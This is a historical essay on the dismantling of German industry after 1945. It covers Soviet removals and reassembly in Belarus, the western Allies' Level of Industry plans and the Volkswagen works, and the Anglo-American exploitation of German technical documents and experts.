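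Orders from Moscow could be exact. An order of April 1945, quoted by Zapariy and colleagues, assigned individual presses and rolling mills from a plant in Budapest to named Soviet factories. The cranes, electrical equipment, tools and spare parts had to go with them. The ministry put four engineers in charge of 250 workers, including 40 fitters and riggers.

Germans did most of the labour in Germany. Arnold (2005), in *Demontagen in der SBZ und Berlin 1945-1948*, writes that the occupiers put hundreds of thousands of people to work on the removals in 1945 and 1946, sometimes under brutal conditions. Many were taking apart the only local source of jobs, so they had little reason to pack carefully. A November 1945 newspaper article, *Russians at Work With “Iron Broom” in Germany* (Papers Past), describes Russian soldiers throwing precision tools and optical machinery into lorries and horse-drawn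 carts "like sacks of potatoes".

### The bottleneck at the border

The Soviets were also dismantling the railways that had to carry the machines. On the main lines they took up the second track, along with signal boxes and telephone cables. With only one track, trains travelling in opposite directions had to wait for each other at passing places. According to the CIA report, railway capacity initially fell by 40 percent, though war damage caused part of the fall.

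Soviet track was about nine centimetres wider than German track, so crews at the border had to move everything into different wagons. At one point the queue of trains waiting at Brest was 100 kilometres long. *Особенности использования немецких репараций в восстановлении промышленности и сельского хозяйства БССР* (Kontsevoi, 2013), a study based on Soviet archives, reports that the main transfer depot at Brest had no lifting gear in March 1946. It had only a narrow-gauge railway and tractors, and the tractors dragged most of the equipment across the ground to the storage yards.

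In December 1945 the Soviets tried to avoid Brest by sending machinery from Berlin by road to the port of Stettin. Lübeck (2005), in *Die Aktionen „Potsdam“ und „112b“ im Rahmen der Reparationsleistungen der Provinz Sachsen*, found that the Soviets seized 3,600 German lorries and tractors for this and for a shipment of sugar. The Province of Saxony had only about 6,200 registered lorries and had to supply 2,000, but only about 1,000 passed inspection. Drivers had to repair broken-down lorries in a wood near Bernau without enough spare parts. The army ran the convoys. The military administration had demanded the lorries, but its responsible officer refused to discuss the operation with German officials. The Soviets never paid the 2.3 million marks the operation cost.

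Germans bore most of the cost of packing and transport, so the Soviet ministries had little reason to leave behind machines of doubtful value. Crews piled up equipment indiscriminately at Stettin and Brest, where much of it decayed.

### Storage and reassembly

The best evidence of what happened to the dismantled machines comes from Belarus, although it received less than 3 percent of those counted in the Soviet totals. Russia got about 70 percent and Ukraine about 20. The war had destroyed more than half of Belarus's national wealth, compared with about 30 percent for the Soviet Union as a whole, so its factories were probably less ready for the machines than those in the Urals or Siberia.

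In the late summer of 1945 the cement works at Krichev had to take 349 wagonloads from a cement works in Oppeln. Trains of 45 to 50 wagons arrived every two days. The staff damaged much of the equipment while unloading it, and the rest rusted in the open. The Communist Party reprimanded the director, but Barabash points out that the works had too few sheds and that unloading and storing so much in two days would have been hard for anyone. The party had already complained in July about incomplete dismantling and bad packing. That autumn it sent 54 factory directors or their deputies to Germany to supervise the removal of plants to Belarus.

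Missing parts could be as serious a problem as rust. At a machine-tool works in Vitebsk in August 1946, electrical equipment, tools and attachments arrived in boxes that did not show which machines they belonged to. Thieves had opened some of the boxes on the way, and without proper lists the works could not tell what they had taken. According to Barabash, officials had drawn up detailed technical papers for all the equipment and given them to the ministries, but these did little to help the Vitebsk works identify the parts. Ministries also divided the machinery of a single German factory among several Soviet ones, and then often moved it again.

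Soviet accounting caused further delays. A committee had to value each item before the factory could pay the state for it. In 1947 a radio works in Minsk left about 8,000 German receivers in an open yard because it had no expert to value them. A piano factory received about 1,200 instruments for repair, and the expert valued only 130 in three months. From May 1947 factories under the machine-tool ministry needed the minister's permission to scrap any reparations equipment, so useless machines could stay on the books for years.

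The paper mill at Dobrush had the worst record of any Belarusian factory that Kontsevoi describes. After passing some German equipment on to other mills, it had 783 wagonloads left. By January 1951 it had released only 129 of these for installation. The other 654 were still stored in sheds with earth floors, where the wind covered the equipment with sand.

Most of the equipment also arrived without people who had used it. Lotysz writes in *Factories on rails* that the Soviets planned to bring 150,000 German technicians and skilled workers, but the counts of specialists who went are far lower. Operation Osoaviakhim took fewer than one specialist for every dismantled site. Without anyone who had run it before, a chemical process was much harder to restart than a lathe.

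### Machines that went back to work

By November 1946 the new Minsk Automobile Works had 3,253 pieces of equipment, of which 3,233 were German reparations. In 1947 it began building lorries of Soviet design. A bicycle works in Minsk was due to receive 1,055 machine tools from the Brennabor bicycle factory in Brandenburg. The Stalin gun factory at Gorky enlarged and modernised its equipment with German machines between 1946 and 1948, according to the CIA's *Stalin Gun Factory No. 92 in Gorkiy*.

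These factories had some advantages over the paper mill at Dobrush. A machine tool is self-contained and can make parts for many products, whereas a paper mill is a single system of vats, rollers, dryers and pipes, and one missing section can stop production. The economist Anthony Sutton made a similar argument in the early 1970s. In Stokes's summary, Sutton claimed that the Soviets had deliberately chosen machine tools and precision instruments, which travel well, and put them to good use. They had practised during the war, when they moved their own factories east to escape the German advance.

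Sutton was right about the machine tools, but the Soviets also took steelworks, brick presses and the frame saws of small sawmills. The machine-tool ministry's factories had received 10,103 pieces of reparations equipment by 1 May 1946 and had installed 3,741 of them, about 37 percent, a month later. Many of the rest had probably arrived only recently, so the low share doesn't prove failure, but it shows that the Soviets were removing machines much faster than they could install them.

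Historians also disagree about how modern the machinery was. Zapariy and colleagues write that the Soviets took only what they lacked and left obsolete equipment in Germany. Kontsevoi finds obsolete machines in Belarus and no evidence of the latest technology. The first study relies on government orders and the second on records from where the equipment arrived, so they may both be accurate about their sources. The clearest example of obsolete machinery is a set of carpet looms built in 1906. A factory in Vitebsk began using them in 1949 and in 1960 passed them to a new factory in Brest, which kept using them.

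### The Kadett, the motorcycles and colour film

The Moskvitch 400 was a copy of the Opel Kadett, a small car that Opel had built at Rüsselsheim before the war. The plant was in the American zone, which made this an unusual case. In the traditional account, the Soviets moved the whole production line to Moscow. According to later Russian accounts, the tooling and drawings had serious gaps, and German engineers in the Soviet zone redrew much of the car. Production began in December 1946 at a Moscow factory that had made a few small cars just before the war. The factory built roughly a quarter of a million copies by 1956, then replaced the car with a model of its own.

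The transfer of the Opel Kadett gave the Soviet Union a mass-produced small car years earlier than it could otherwise have expected. The design was already old, but that mattered little in a country with hardly any private cars. Opel restarted car production in 1947 with a different model, the Olympia, and did not sell another Kadett until 1962.

The Soviets stripped the DKW works at Zschopau in Saxony. DKW had been one of the world's largest motorcycle makers before the war. Much of the equipment went to Izhevsk, where an arms factory had already made motorcycles in the 1930s. DKW engineers went there too, including the designer Hermann Weber, who died in Izhevsk in 1948. The Izhevsk factory began making a copy of the DKW NZ 350 in 1946 and developed a long line of motorcycles from it. A Moscow factory copied Weber's smaller RT 125.

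BSA in Britain and Harley-Davidson in the United States also copied the RT 125 in the late 1940s, without the machinery from Zschopau. They already had modern factories, so they needed only the design. The Soviet Union was short of machine tools, so the equipment was probably as valuable to its motorcycle industry as the drawings.

The Soviets took the machines from the Zschopau factory in 1945, but enough skilled people stayed to make the factory a leader in its field again. It was making motorcycles again by about 1950, and its engineers went on to build some of the fastest two-stroke racing engines in the world. In 1961 the factory's rider Ernst Degner, who was also an engineer, defected and took his knowledge of the engines to Suzuki, which won its first world championship the next year.

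Colour film production was harder to move. The Agfa works at Wolfen made a film with three main layers, each sensitive to a different colour and containing chemicals that formed a dye during development. Workers had to apply these layers evenly, a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, in the dark. A small change in the gelatine or the other chemicals could spoil the colour.

The Soviets first used captured film stock, notably for *The Stone Flower*, a feature film of 1946. They then moved part of the Wolfen film plant to Shostka in Ukraine, with German specialists to help set it up, and left the rest in Germany under Soviet ownership. The Shostka plant did produce colour film, but its film had a reputation for uneven quality, and the Soviet Union continued to take film from Wolfen. This allows a rough comparison between moving a plant and running it where it stood. Wolfen, which kept its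 workforce and suppliers, seems to have made the better film, but it also had years of experience.

### Coal, power and the argument from scarcity

Mining and power equipment had the most obvious use in the Soviet Union because the retreating German army had wrecked power stations and flooded coal mines, especially in the Donets basin in Ukraine. The Soviet administration announced a halt to dismantling in January 1947 but made an exception for seven coal mines in its zone. It needed their machinery to rebuild mines in Russia, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *German Mine Equipment Dismantled By Russians* (1947), which reports that the removals began that summer.

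A turbine and its generator can supply electricity wherever there is fuel, water and a grid. Soviet engineers also knew German equipment well, because the Soviet Union had bought a lot of it in the 1930s. Mining machinery was harder to transfer. The eastern zone mined mostly brown coal from open pits, and the giant excavators used there were no use in the deep mines of the Donets basin, although pumps, motors and switchgear could be reused.

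Coal was short in the Soviet zone too, so part of one coalfield's gain was another's loss. But a Soviet official had good reason to put his own country first. Time's *International* quotes a Soviet colonel whose engineers were dismantling a power plant in Bavaria that the Allies had assigned to the Soviet Union. They were working hastily but "with loving care". The colonel said that reparations were "an absolutely vital part of our national economy" and that economic need mattered more than the damage to his country's reputation abroad.

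By the colonel's argument, even the carpet looms of 1906 were worth taking. An American factory would have scrapped them, but the Soviet Union had few looms of any kind. In this sense, critics who judged the removals by the age or price of the machinery were using the wrong measure. By July 1949 German machines made up more than a third of the value of the equipment at a hosiery factory in Vitebsk.

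Scarcity hardly justifies the losses in transit, however, since letting a machine rust is more wasteful when machines are scarce. Slower removals would have wasted less, as the Soviet government seems to have recognised when it made the later waves more systematic. In the summer of 1945, though, it did not know how long it would be able to act freely in Germany, and it would lose any machine it left in the western sectors of Berlin, which it was about to hand over.

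### Estimates of what the Soviets took

Estimates of the number of dismantled plants have risen over time. Gustav Harmssen, a Bremen politician who made the best-known early studies, counted up to 2,100. The CIA's report lists 2,351, including 64 east of the new Polish border, and estimates that the true total was at least 2,500. Of the listed plants, 617 were engineering works and only 183 made aircraft, rockets, arms or ammunition. In 1993 the economic historian Rainer Karlsch used East German lists to estimate a total of up to 2,500. In *Die Wirtschaft im geteilten und vereinten Deutschland* (Eckart and Roesler, 1999), he raised the figure to about 3,400 because complete Soviet lists had come to light.

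Arnold gives about 3,470 sites and 5.1 million tonnes of material. Shipments to Belarus averaged about 12 tonnes a wagon, and at that rate the total would be some 400,000 wagonloads. Earlier German counts were lower partly because the Soviets had at first forbidden inventories and confiscated the records of dismantled plants. The counts may also differ because a "site" on a Soviet list was not always a whole factory.

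Estimates of the share of capacity lost vary more. According to Karlsch's publisher, Aufbau Verlage, the 1993 study found that the east lost about a third of its industrial capacity and the west 3 to 5 percent. The CIA's report puts the eastern loss at 40 percent of 1936 capacity or 64 percent of 1944 capacity. The year matters because German industry expanded by nearly half in between. The CIA also calculated the loss by subtracting the capacity left in 1947 from the earlier capacity, so its figures can include bomb damage and wear. According to Stokes, Karlsch put war damage in the zone at 15 percent of 1944 capacity.

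The losses varied widely between industries. By the autumn of 1946 the zone could make no aluminium or magnesium, and the Soviets had removed 95 percent of its plant for making car tyres. The machine-tool industry had lost about a quarter of its capacity in the fighting and then another 53 percent to dismantling. The car industry lost 80 percent.

Estimates of the total value depend heavily on their assumptions. The CIA's report puts it at about 14 billion Reichsmarks at 1936 prices. It uses the insured value of German businesses to estimate that industry had movable equipment worth 55 billion marks in 1944. After subtracting the Saar and the regions that Germany lost in the east, it assigns 41 percent of the rest, or 21 billion, to the Soviet zone and Berlin, and assumes that the Soviets took two-thirds of that.

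Harmssen estimated only 6.3 billion. He left out wartime investment and assumed that machines had suffered as much war damage as buildings, though most machines had survived. Both choices probably made his estimate too low, but the CIA's assumption of two-thirds looks too high. With Karlsch's one-third, the CIA's method would give 7 billion, close to Harmssen's estimate.

The Soviets credited Germany with much less. They counted only what a machine was worth for reassembly in the Soviet Union. In many industries they assumed an average working life of only 15 or 16 years, so they gave no credit for a plant built before 1930. Dismantling even a newer plant could cost twice the value they credited. This was unfair to the Germans, but the low valuation may often have been closer to what the equipment was worth to a Soviet factory.

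Politics also affected the published totals. Karlsch notes that East German officials played down the reparations until 1989, while western writers tended to exaggerate them, in some cases by counting the same items twice.

Estimates of the railway track removed vary less. The CIA's report gives about 10,000 kilometres. Alternative Wirtschaftspolitik, a later German account, gives 11,800, of which 6,300 were second tracks. It says that the network shrank by about half, which is true of the length of track, but most of the lines that lost a second track stayed open.

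Some historians have argued that the removals helped East Germany by forcing it to modernise. Karlsch replies that, if so, the industries that lost everything should have grown fastest. Stokes takes a middle position. Much of the equipment was worn out or built for war production, and the zone could have lost a third of its capacity and still produced as much as in 1936. But the Soviets took more than this surplus in several important industries, and East Germany lacked the money to replace the lost equipment quickly.

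### Factories left in Germany

In 1946 the Soviet government suspended the dismantling of several large works, such as Krupp-Gruson in Magdeburg, and in September it transferred about 130 plants to Soviet joint-stock companies, known by their German initials as SAGs. The plants stayed in Germany with their German workers, but the Soviet state owned them and took their output as reparations. Gisborne Herald's *Soviet Trusts* (1946) puts the number of plants at about 200, perhaps because it includes some that were never on a dismantling list. It reports that the companies ran their machines in three shifts a day and planned to move the machines to Russia eventually. By 1948 the SAGs produced 22 percent of the zone's industrial output, according to East German statistics quoted by gvoon (1964).

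Svensk Tidskrift, a Swedish journal hostile to Soviet policy, explained the change as a way to avoid losses and damage on the long journey east, which fits the evidence from Brest and Belarus. A factory left in Germany could also make its next delivery within weeks, instead of producing nothing while it sat in crates. The largest chemical works, at Leuna and Schkopau, were among the SAGs. They would have been far harder to move than a hall of lathes because they had miles of pipes and many vessels built for one site, and depended on thousands of workers who knew the plant.

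The Soviet leaders had other reasons to leave factories in Germany. Moscow's planners had drawn up a one-year plan for German deliveries, which those factories would have to produce. Dismantling was also turning German workers against the Soviets and their allies in the Socialist Unity Party. By 1946, the first wave of dismantling had already taken many of the best and most easily moved machines.

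The Soviets therefore made the change only partly because they accepted that machinery was worth less without its workforce. A few weeks after creating the SAGs, they stripped Zeiss and the aircraft factories, and they later dismantled some SAG plants too. In weapons work, secrecy and the ban on arms production in Germany mattered more to them than efficiency, but they had come to prefer the products of most other complicated plants to the machinery.

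By most estimates, deliveries from current production were eventually worth several times as much as the dismantled equipment. CIA's *Fulfilment of Reparations Plans During 1949* reports that shortages of materials forced the authorities to lower that year's quota and postpone some orders until 1950. In some cases they raised the prices they credited, which increased the value of the deliveries without adding any goods. The earlier removals had made the shortages worse, because a factory that still had its machines could stand idle if the Soviets had dismantled its supplier. The Soviet Union returned the last SAGs to East Germany at the start of 1954, except for the uranium mines.

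## Dismantling in the western zones

In March 1946 the four occupying powers agreed to cut German industry to about half its pre-war level. The western Allies carried out only a small part of this plan, and their zones lost far less of their industry than the Soviet zone did. The main reason was that the United States and Britain were paying to feed the Germans in their zones, and each factory they removed made it harder for those Germans to pay for their own food.

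### The Level of Industry plan

The Potsdam conference had promised the victors Germany's surplus equipment without defining how much was surplus. Economists from the four powers held 64 meetings to calculate the amount, according to *A year of Potsdam, the German economy since the surrender*, a 1946 report by the American military government (OMGUS). They estimated what 66.5 million Germans would consume in 1949, what the country would have to export to pay for its imports, and how much basic industry both would require. Any capacity beyond that was available as reparations. The calculation treated Germany as a single economy, so it depended on food and goods moving freely between the zones.

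The resulting Level of Industry plan banned 14 products, including aluminium, synthetic fuel and ball bearings, although Germany could keep making some of them until it could afford to import them. The plan limited machine tools to 11.4 percent of 1938 production and passenger cars to 16 percent of 1936 production. It set no limit on bicycles, furniture or glass. Steel caused the most argument. The Soviet Union had first proposed a limit of 3 million tons a year and Britain 12 million, and according to TIME they settled on 5.8 million.

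The plan led to a list of about 1,800 companies, more than 1,600 of them in the British and American zones.

The removals had several conflicting aims. Disarmament meant destroying explosives works and aircraft factories, whether or not anyone wanted the machines. Crews in the American zone usually removed the general-purpose equipment before demolishing the rest. To serve as compensation, machines had to arrive in working order at a factory that could use them.

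Many Germans suspected that dismantling was also meant to remove competitors. They had some grounds, since the plan cut exports of machinery, electrical goods, optics and other metal products to 37 percent of their 1936 level and encouraged Germany to sell coal and textiles instead. British and French manufacturers of machine tools would have gained from this even if disarmament was the only motive. But Britain, which had the most to fear from German exports, argued for the highest steel limit. Commercial rivalry may have influenced the choice of particular plants, but it is a poor explanation for the plan as a whole.

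### The American halt

On 4 May 1946 General Lucius Clay, the deputy American military governor, stopped dismantling in the American zone, except at explosives works and at 24 plants that the Allies had already promised as advance reparations. The order applied to all the countries that were due to receive plants, although histories often describe it as a halt to deliveries to the Soviet Union. Those deliveries continued for a while, and four of the five ships that carried reparations from Bremen to the Soviet Union between April and July sailed after Clay's order.

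Clay argued that the surplus existed only if the zones shared what they had. They were not sharing, and the American zone had never grown enough food for itself. It now had about 17 million people, over 3 million more than before the war, and by the end of June the Americans had distributed about 726,000 tons of imported food there. If the zone had to support itself, it might need the factories on the list. Edwin Pauley, the American reparations negotiator, said that no commander could go ahead until he knew whether he was running part of a country or "an independent economy" (TIME's *Boardinghouse Reach*).

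The halt was also a bargaining move. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union wanted western machinery badly enough to accept a common economic policy. The move failed because the Soviet Union was already getting much more from its own zone.

The United States never returned to the original bargain. In August 1947 a U.S. State Department telegram advised against resuming deliveries before a foreign ministers' meeting in November. In June 1948, just after the Soviets blockaded Berlin, Clay and his British counterpart, Brian Robertson, agreed to delay telling the Soviets that reparations would resume (U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom*). By September 1949 American officials estimated that the Soviet Union had already received nearly all of the 10 percent it was due free of charge. They decided to give the other claimants the plants still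 set aside for the Soviet Union, according to another U.S. State Department telegram.

### The shrinking list

In August 1947 the United States and Britain, which had merged the economies of their zones, replaced the 1946 limits with much higher ones. The new limits covered only the merged zones, while the old ones had covered all of Germany.

| Product | 1946 limit, all Germany | 1947 limit, merged zones |
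|---|---|---|
| Steel (tons a year) | 5.8 million | 10.7 million |
| Passenger cars a year | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Machine tools a year (Reichsmarks) | 74 million | 170 million |

The aim was to make the two zones self-supporting. The *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947), available in the GHDI online history archive, estimates that they would need imports worth at least 2 billion dollars a year and would have to export at least 15 percent more than in 1936. Toys and textiles could not bring in that much. The area had also bought much of its electrical equipment from Berlin before the war, but the Soviets had since stripped the industry there almost completely, so the planners kept nearly all the electrical factories in the west.

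In October the two powers published a list of 682 plants, 496 of them in the British zone (Papers Past's *May Use Troops To Dismantle Industry*). The list included 380 ordinary industrial plants, and the rest were war plants. Plants in the French zone brought the total to 858.

Even the shorter list became hard to defend once Marshall aid began in 1948, because the United States was paying to rebuild western Europe's industry while its allies dismantled some of the plants that could have supplied it. An American committee under the industrialist George Humphrey reviewed the list, and in April 1949 the three western governments took 159 plants off it, in whole or in part. The State Department said it wanted to bring dismantling "into harmony with the European Recovery Programme", the official name for Marshall aid (Papers Past's *Sharp Reduction*).

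The remaining removals met open resistance. On 14 June 1949 Belgian troops with armoured vehicles broke through barricades that workers had built at a synthetic fuel plant in Bergkamen, in the Ruhr. The plant was one of 11 synthetic fuel and rubber works that the Allies spared in the Petersberg Agreement of 22 November 1949, along with seven steelworks and all the plants in Berlin still on the dismantling list. In return, West Germany's new chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, agreed to cooperate with the Allied disarmament board and to apply to join the international authority that controlled the Ruhr's coal and steel. GHDI's *The Petersberg Agreement* (1949) shows that the Allies still limited steel production, now to 11.1 million tons a year. Removals at other sites went on into 1950 and then ended.

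### Dividing the equipment

The western claimants had set up the Inter-Allied Reparation Agency in Brussels, with 18 member countries from the United States to Albania, to share out what they received. CVCE's *Final Act of the Paris Conference on Reparation* (1945) puts industrial equipment and ships in one category and all other assets, such as German property abroad, in another, and gives each country a percentage of each. Britain was to get 27.8 percent of the equipment and ships, and France 22.8 percent. The United States, which had little use for more machinery, was to get only 11.8 percent of this category but 28 percent of the other assets.

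The agency could distribute only what the zone commanders released, and they released it slowly. By the end of 1947 it had received 261 plants or parts of plants and assigned equipment from 197 of them, according to *Inter Allied Reparation Agency*, a summary in the journal International Organization. In late 1946 much of what it received was general-purpose lathes from war plants. These were easy to divide among 18 countries, but a country hoping for a complete factory needed much more equipment than that.

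German historians usually put the number of plants dismantled in the western zones at 668, though some of these lost only part of their equipment. This is close to the number left on the Allied list of 858 plants, about 680, after the Allies dropped 159 in April 1949 and spared another 18 at Petersberg.

The western Allies clearly took much less than American planners had intended. In July 1945 the planners proposed removing equipment worth between 1.2 and 1.7 billion dollars from what became the western zones (U.S. State Department's *Preliminary Estimates of Capital Removals Required To Reduce German War Potential*). The Inter-Allied Reparation Agency expected its members to receive 517 million dollars in all, including ships and German assets abroad as well as machinery (*Inter-Allied Reparation Agency*). This total leaves out the Soviet share.

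A common German estimate for the dismantled plants alone is 5.4 billion Deutschmarks, about 1.3 billion dollars at the exchange rate of the early 1950s. The Allied formula was bound to give a lower figure. It took each machine's replacement cost in 1938 and subtracted war damage and depreciation, counting each year of wartime use as 1.35 years of wear. It also left out the cost of delivery and installation.

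The first plant the Americans shipped was part of the Kugelfischer ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt, a famous target for American bombers. The machines left for Bremen on 31 March 1946 and continued by sea to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union probably put them to use, because it had mass-produced bearings since the 1930s and had people who knew how to run such machines.

Greece received some dismantled machinery, but it stood in the open in the port of Hamburg for years. A photograph in the German picture archive SZ Photo shows the rusted parts. The Greek government sold the machinery to England as scrap for £330,000. Greece had far less industry than the Soviet Union, so it had fewer factories ready to take such machines, and it was fighting a civil war until 1949. As at the Dobrush paper mill in Belarus, the machines were worth little because their owner could not install them.

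### Volkswagen

The Volkswagen works at Wolfsburg, in the British zone, was large, fairly new and available, yet no foreign carmaker took it. A Nazi labour organisation had founded it in 1938 to mass-produce a cheap car designed by Ferdinand Porsche. During the war it made military vehicles and weapons, largely with forced labour. Bombing badly damaged the buildings, but most of the machines survived, partly because managers had moved many elsewhere.

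In August 1945 the British Army sent Ivan Hirst, a 29-year-old major and engineer, to take charge of the car works in Wolfsburg. The occupation forces were short of transport and soon ordered 20,000 cars. The order kept the machines there, at first only for as long as the British needed cars.

In late 1945 the French government invited Ferdinand Porsche to discuss building a version of the Volkswagen in France, possibly with machinery from Wolfsburg. French carmakers objected to a new state-backed competitor, and keeping it out meant leaving the factory in Germany. The talks collapsed, and the French arrested Porsche that December for his part in the wartime use of French factories and workers.

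Engineers from the Rootes group, one of Britain's main carmakers, tested a captured Volkswagen for the British technical investigators. They found it noisy and crude, and saw nothing in the design worth copying. In a well-known story, William Rootes, the head of the group, told Hirst that it was foolish to think of building cars at the Volkswagen factory.

Henry Ford II, the head of the Ford Motor Company, considered a deal over the Volkswagen works in early 1948 but also turned it down. Ford already had a factory in Cologne. Nobody was sure who legally owned the Volkswagen works, which was only a few miles from the Soviet zone.

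These refusals were reasonable given the state of the factory at the time, though they look foolish now. Wolfsburg made about 10,000 cars in 1946 and about 9,000 in 1947. It was short of coal, steel and housing, and many new workers soon left. Its large presses were built to make one unusual car, so a company that did not want the car had little reason to want them. The 1946 plan also limited all of Germany's carmakers together to 40,000 passenger cars a year, fewer than this one factory had been built to produce.

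To restore production, the works mainly needed workers and parts. The forced labourers had left, so it hired refugees and returning prisoners of war, many of whom it had to train. When carburettors ran out, Hirst had the factory make the larger carburettor parts and found Voigtländer, a camera company in nearby Brunswick, to make the small ones. He also made inspection stricter. The British used their authority to get the factory scarce steel.

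In January 1948 the British appointed Heinz Nordhoff as general manager of Volkswagen. He had run Opel's truck factory at Brandenburg, which the Soviets had since dismantled. At Volkswagen he worked on quality, costs and the dealer and repair network. The factory made about 19,000 vehicles in 1948, 46,000 in 1949 and 90,000 in 1950. The British handed control to the German authorities in October 1949. The millionth Beetle left the factory in August 1955.

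Volkswagen's output rose about fivefold between 1947 and 1949, mostly on machines the factory already had. Nordhoff, who usually gets the credit, took over an organisation that Hirst had already rebuilt. The currency reform of June 1948 also helped, because it gave Germans money worth earning and brought hoarded materials back onto the market. Rootes could have taken the presses to England, but it would have had to supply nearly everything else that made the car a success, including managers who believed in it.

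### Did dismantling modernise West German industry?

By the 1950s some people in Britain were complaining that dismantling had helped West Germany. A German company that lost a lathe from the 1920s had to buy a new one, often with Marshall aid, while its British competitor kept using its old one. The August Thyssen steelworks at Duisburg seems to fit this argument. Crews were still dismantling it in 1949, and by 1955 it had a modern mill for rolling wide steel strip.

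The argument depends on the Allies having taken mostly old equipment, but the 1946 plan called for leaving the older steel plants in Germany as far as practicable. Much of the other machinery in the western zones was fairly new, because German industry had invested heavily during the war. Even after the bombing and the early removals, western Germany had more industrial plant in 1948 than in 1936.

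The share of capacity removed was also too small to explain much of the later growth in output. If the western zones had lost 5 percent of their capacity, the top of Karlsch's range of 3 to 5 percent, and the owners had replaced all of it with machines twice as productive, total capacity would have been 5 percent higher than before the dismantling. West German industrial output roughly tripled between 1948 and 1955.

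Replacing the lost machines also used money that could have bought additional ones. Karlsch's publisher, Aufbau Verlage, states that Marshall aid more than made up for the western losses, but that benefit came from the aid. A company that received aid and still had its old lathe could have chosen to scrap it. Dismantling could have helped only if managers would otherwise have kept outdated equipment for too long. This may have happened at some companies, particularly where an empty hall let engineers plan a better layout. But Volkswagen, one of the great successes of the recovery, had kept its machines.

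## Reports, patents and blueprints: taking knowledge on paper

The western Allies took few factories, but they copied German technical papers in enormous numbers. Copies were cheap, could be sent to any number of factories at home, and left the originals in Germany. American and British officials at first hoped to modernize whole industries this way. Within about a year, British manufacturers were complaining that the reports left out what they most needed. Many French officials had doubted from the start that German technology could be transferred successfully to other countries.

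### From target lists to public sale

During the war, the Combined Intelligence Objectives Sub-committee (CIOS), an Anglo-American body at Eisenhower's headquarters, decided which German sites to search. It put the most important on a secret Black List and the others on Grey and White lists. Units called T-Forces advanced with the armies to secure the sites. According to O'Reagan's *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (2014), the original aim was to find military technology that would help in the war against Japan.

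CIOS ended when the joint command was dissolved in July 1945. The Field Information Agency, Technical (FIAT) took over the American work, and the British Intelligence Objectives Sub-committee (BIOS) took over the British work under the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for industry and patents. By then both countries wanted civilian technology as well as weapons.

The Board of Trade recruited investigators from British companies and gave them uniforms, honorary military ranks and transport. They inspected German factories, questioned the staff and wrote reports for the rest of their industry. BIOS tried to put rival companies on the same team so that no company could keep the best finds to itself. The Allies held some German scientists for interrogation in a camp code-named Dustbin. Captured documents went to the Halstead Exploiting Centre in Kent, where staff sorted and translated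 them, according to Knowles's (2023) review of *British Exploitation of German Science and Technology, 1943–1949*.

The investigators studied jet engines and synthetic fuel, but also watches, toys and butter-making machinery. Much of what they found was made public. In August 1945 Truman ordered the prompt release of captured industrial information, and the Commerce Department issued weekly lists of what was available. The Soviet embassy routinely bought the American and British reports, at an estimated cost of more than 400,000 dollars a year. BIOS sent copies to libraries in industrial cities. Some county libraries complained that they had been left out, while some city libraries asked for fewer reports because they lacked readers and shelf space. *British Exploitation of German Science and Technology from War to Post-War, 1943-1948* (Hall, 2016) describes the work as planned government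 policy, though with some smash-and-grab methods.

By the end of June 1946, FIAT had processed over 29,000 reports and confiscated 55 tons of documents. British investigators wrote about 1,900 reports on non-military subjects. In a later article, O'Reagan estimates that the American programme screened about 3 billion pages and selected tens of millions. A thousand people looking at one page a second, eight hours a day, would have needed more than a hundred working days to see them all. The screeners therefore probably judged most files by their labels or first few sheets.

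### Why the reports fell short

Sorting the documents was the first difficulty. In February 1946 the head of a British processing unit estimated that at most 5 percent of the documents in any batch had real value to industry. Only an expert could find them, because the titles didn't show which ones were valuable. The Americans microfilmed the files of the German patent office and gave Britain copies, but denied France and the Soviet Union full access. Most of the information went unused, according to Malone's *Book Review* of O'Reagan's 2019 book on the subject. By 1947 American officials were complaining of "literally hundreds of tons of undigested data" in Europe and Japan. Cassidy notes that many reels of microfilm went unread because nobody had made an index.

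Even the better reports often gave companies too little information to use German processes. British officials were proud of theirs, and John Green, the head of the American effort, admitted to envying them. BIOS claimed to have sent about 10,000 investigators to Germany, compared with about 600 from the United States. But in July 1946 an official at the Ministry of Fuel and Power wrote that few if any BIOS reports held enough information for a company to introduce a German process. The Board of Trade came to agree, especially for companies that did little research of their own, which were often the small companies that public reports were supposed to help most.

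On a short visit to a factory, a team could record the layout, materials and temperatures, but not everything the technicians knew about correcting faults. In May 1946 Courtaulds, a British textile and chemical company, asked to go back to a plant at Dormagen that belonged to IG Farben, the German chemical combine. A team had already visited the plant, but Courtaulds wanted to build a new plant of its own and could get the necessary information only from the Dormagen technicians.

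The Association of British Chemical Manufacturers made the same complaint on behalf of its whole industry. In October 1946 it told BIOS that "much of the 'know how' is impossible to put into words", and that its members had not gone to so much trouble just to collect reports. It wanted individual companies to make follow-up visits, which would save them much of the usual trial and error in setting up a plant.

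American machine-tool makers had trouble even writing their reports. The head of their trade association said that engineers came back from Germany with plenty to report but could not express it. He suggested sending an advertising copywriter to London, which does not seem to have worked. The Good-All Electric Manufacturing Company wanted to send mechanics instead, because a mechanic who had looked over a machine would better understand how to make it than one who had only seen photographs.

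Theoretical skills, like manual ones, could be hard to learn from paper. O'Reagan's article cites the historian David Kaiser on Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations about particles. Physicists found it nearly impossible to learn to use the diagrams from published papers and usually had to learn from someone who already used them.

### The Darwin Panel

Britain also began to recruit Germans for civilian industry. A committee under Sir Charles Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist, chose the candidates. At its first formal meeting, in December 1945, Darwin said that employing German experts was far better than interrogating them, because British industry could use their full experience and criticism only by employing them.

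Any company could read a report, but a German chemist could work for only one employer at a time, so the Darwin Panel had to decide who should benefit from German recruits. The Board of Trade wanted to place them with individual companies and saw little point in bringing them over otherwise. The foreign secretary objected that knowledge gained through the state's power should serve the public. The panel therefore agreed to place Germans in government laboratories and shared industrial research associations whenever possible, although these were further from the factories that needed practical help.

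The panel also voted, by six to four, to give the Americans its lists of the Germans it wanted. The members from the trade departments voted against. British officials wanted American help but feared that the Americans would make better offers.

Policy began to favour individual companies after July 1946. Officials admitted that the companies that sent investigators already got most of the benefit. They agreed to let single companies make longer visits and write shorter reports, as long as they paid the German companies. O'Reagan repeats a story from T-Force veterans about H. L. Muschamp, a textile investigator who ordered the unit to ship machine tools to his own company. An officer refused because T-Force could ship only to government agencies. Two days later, London told the unit to address the machines to the Ministry of Supply, care of H. L. Muschamp Ltd.

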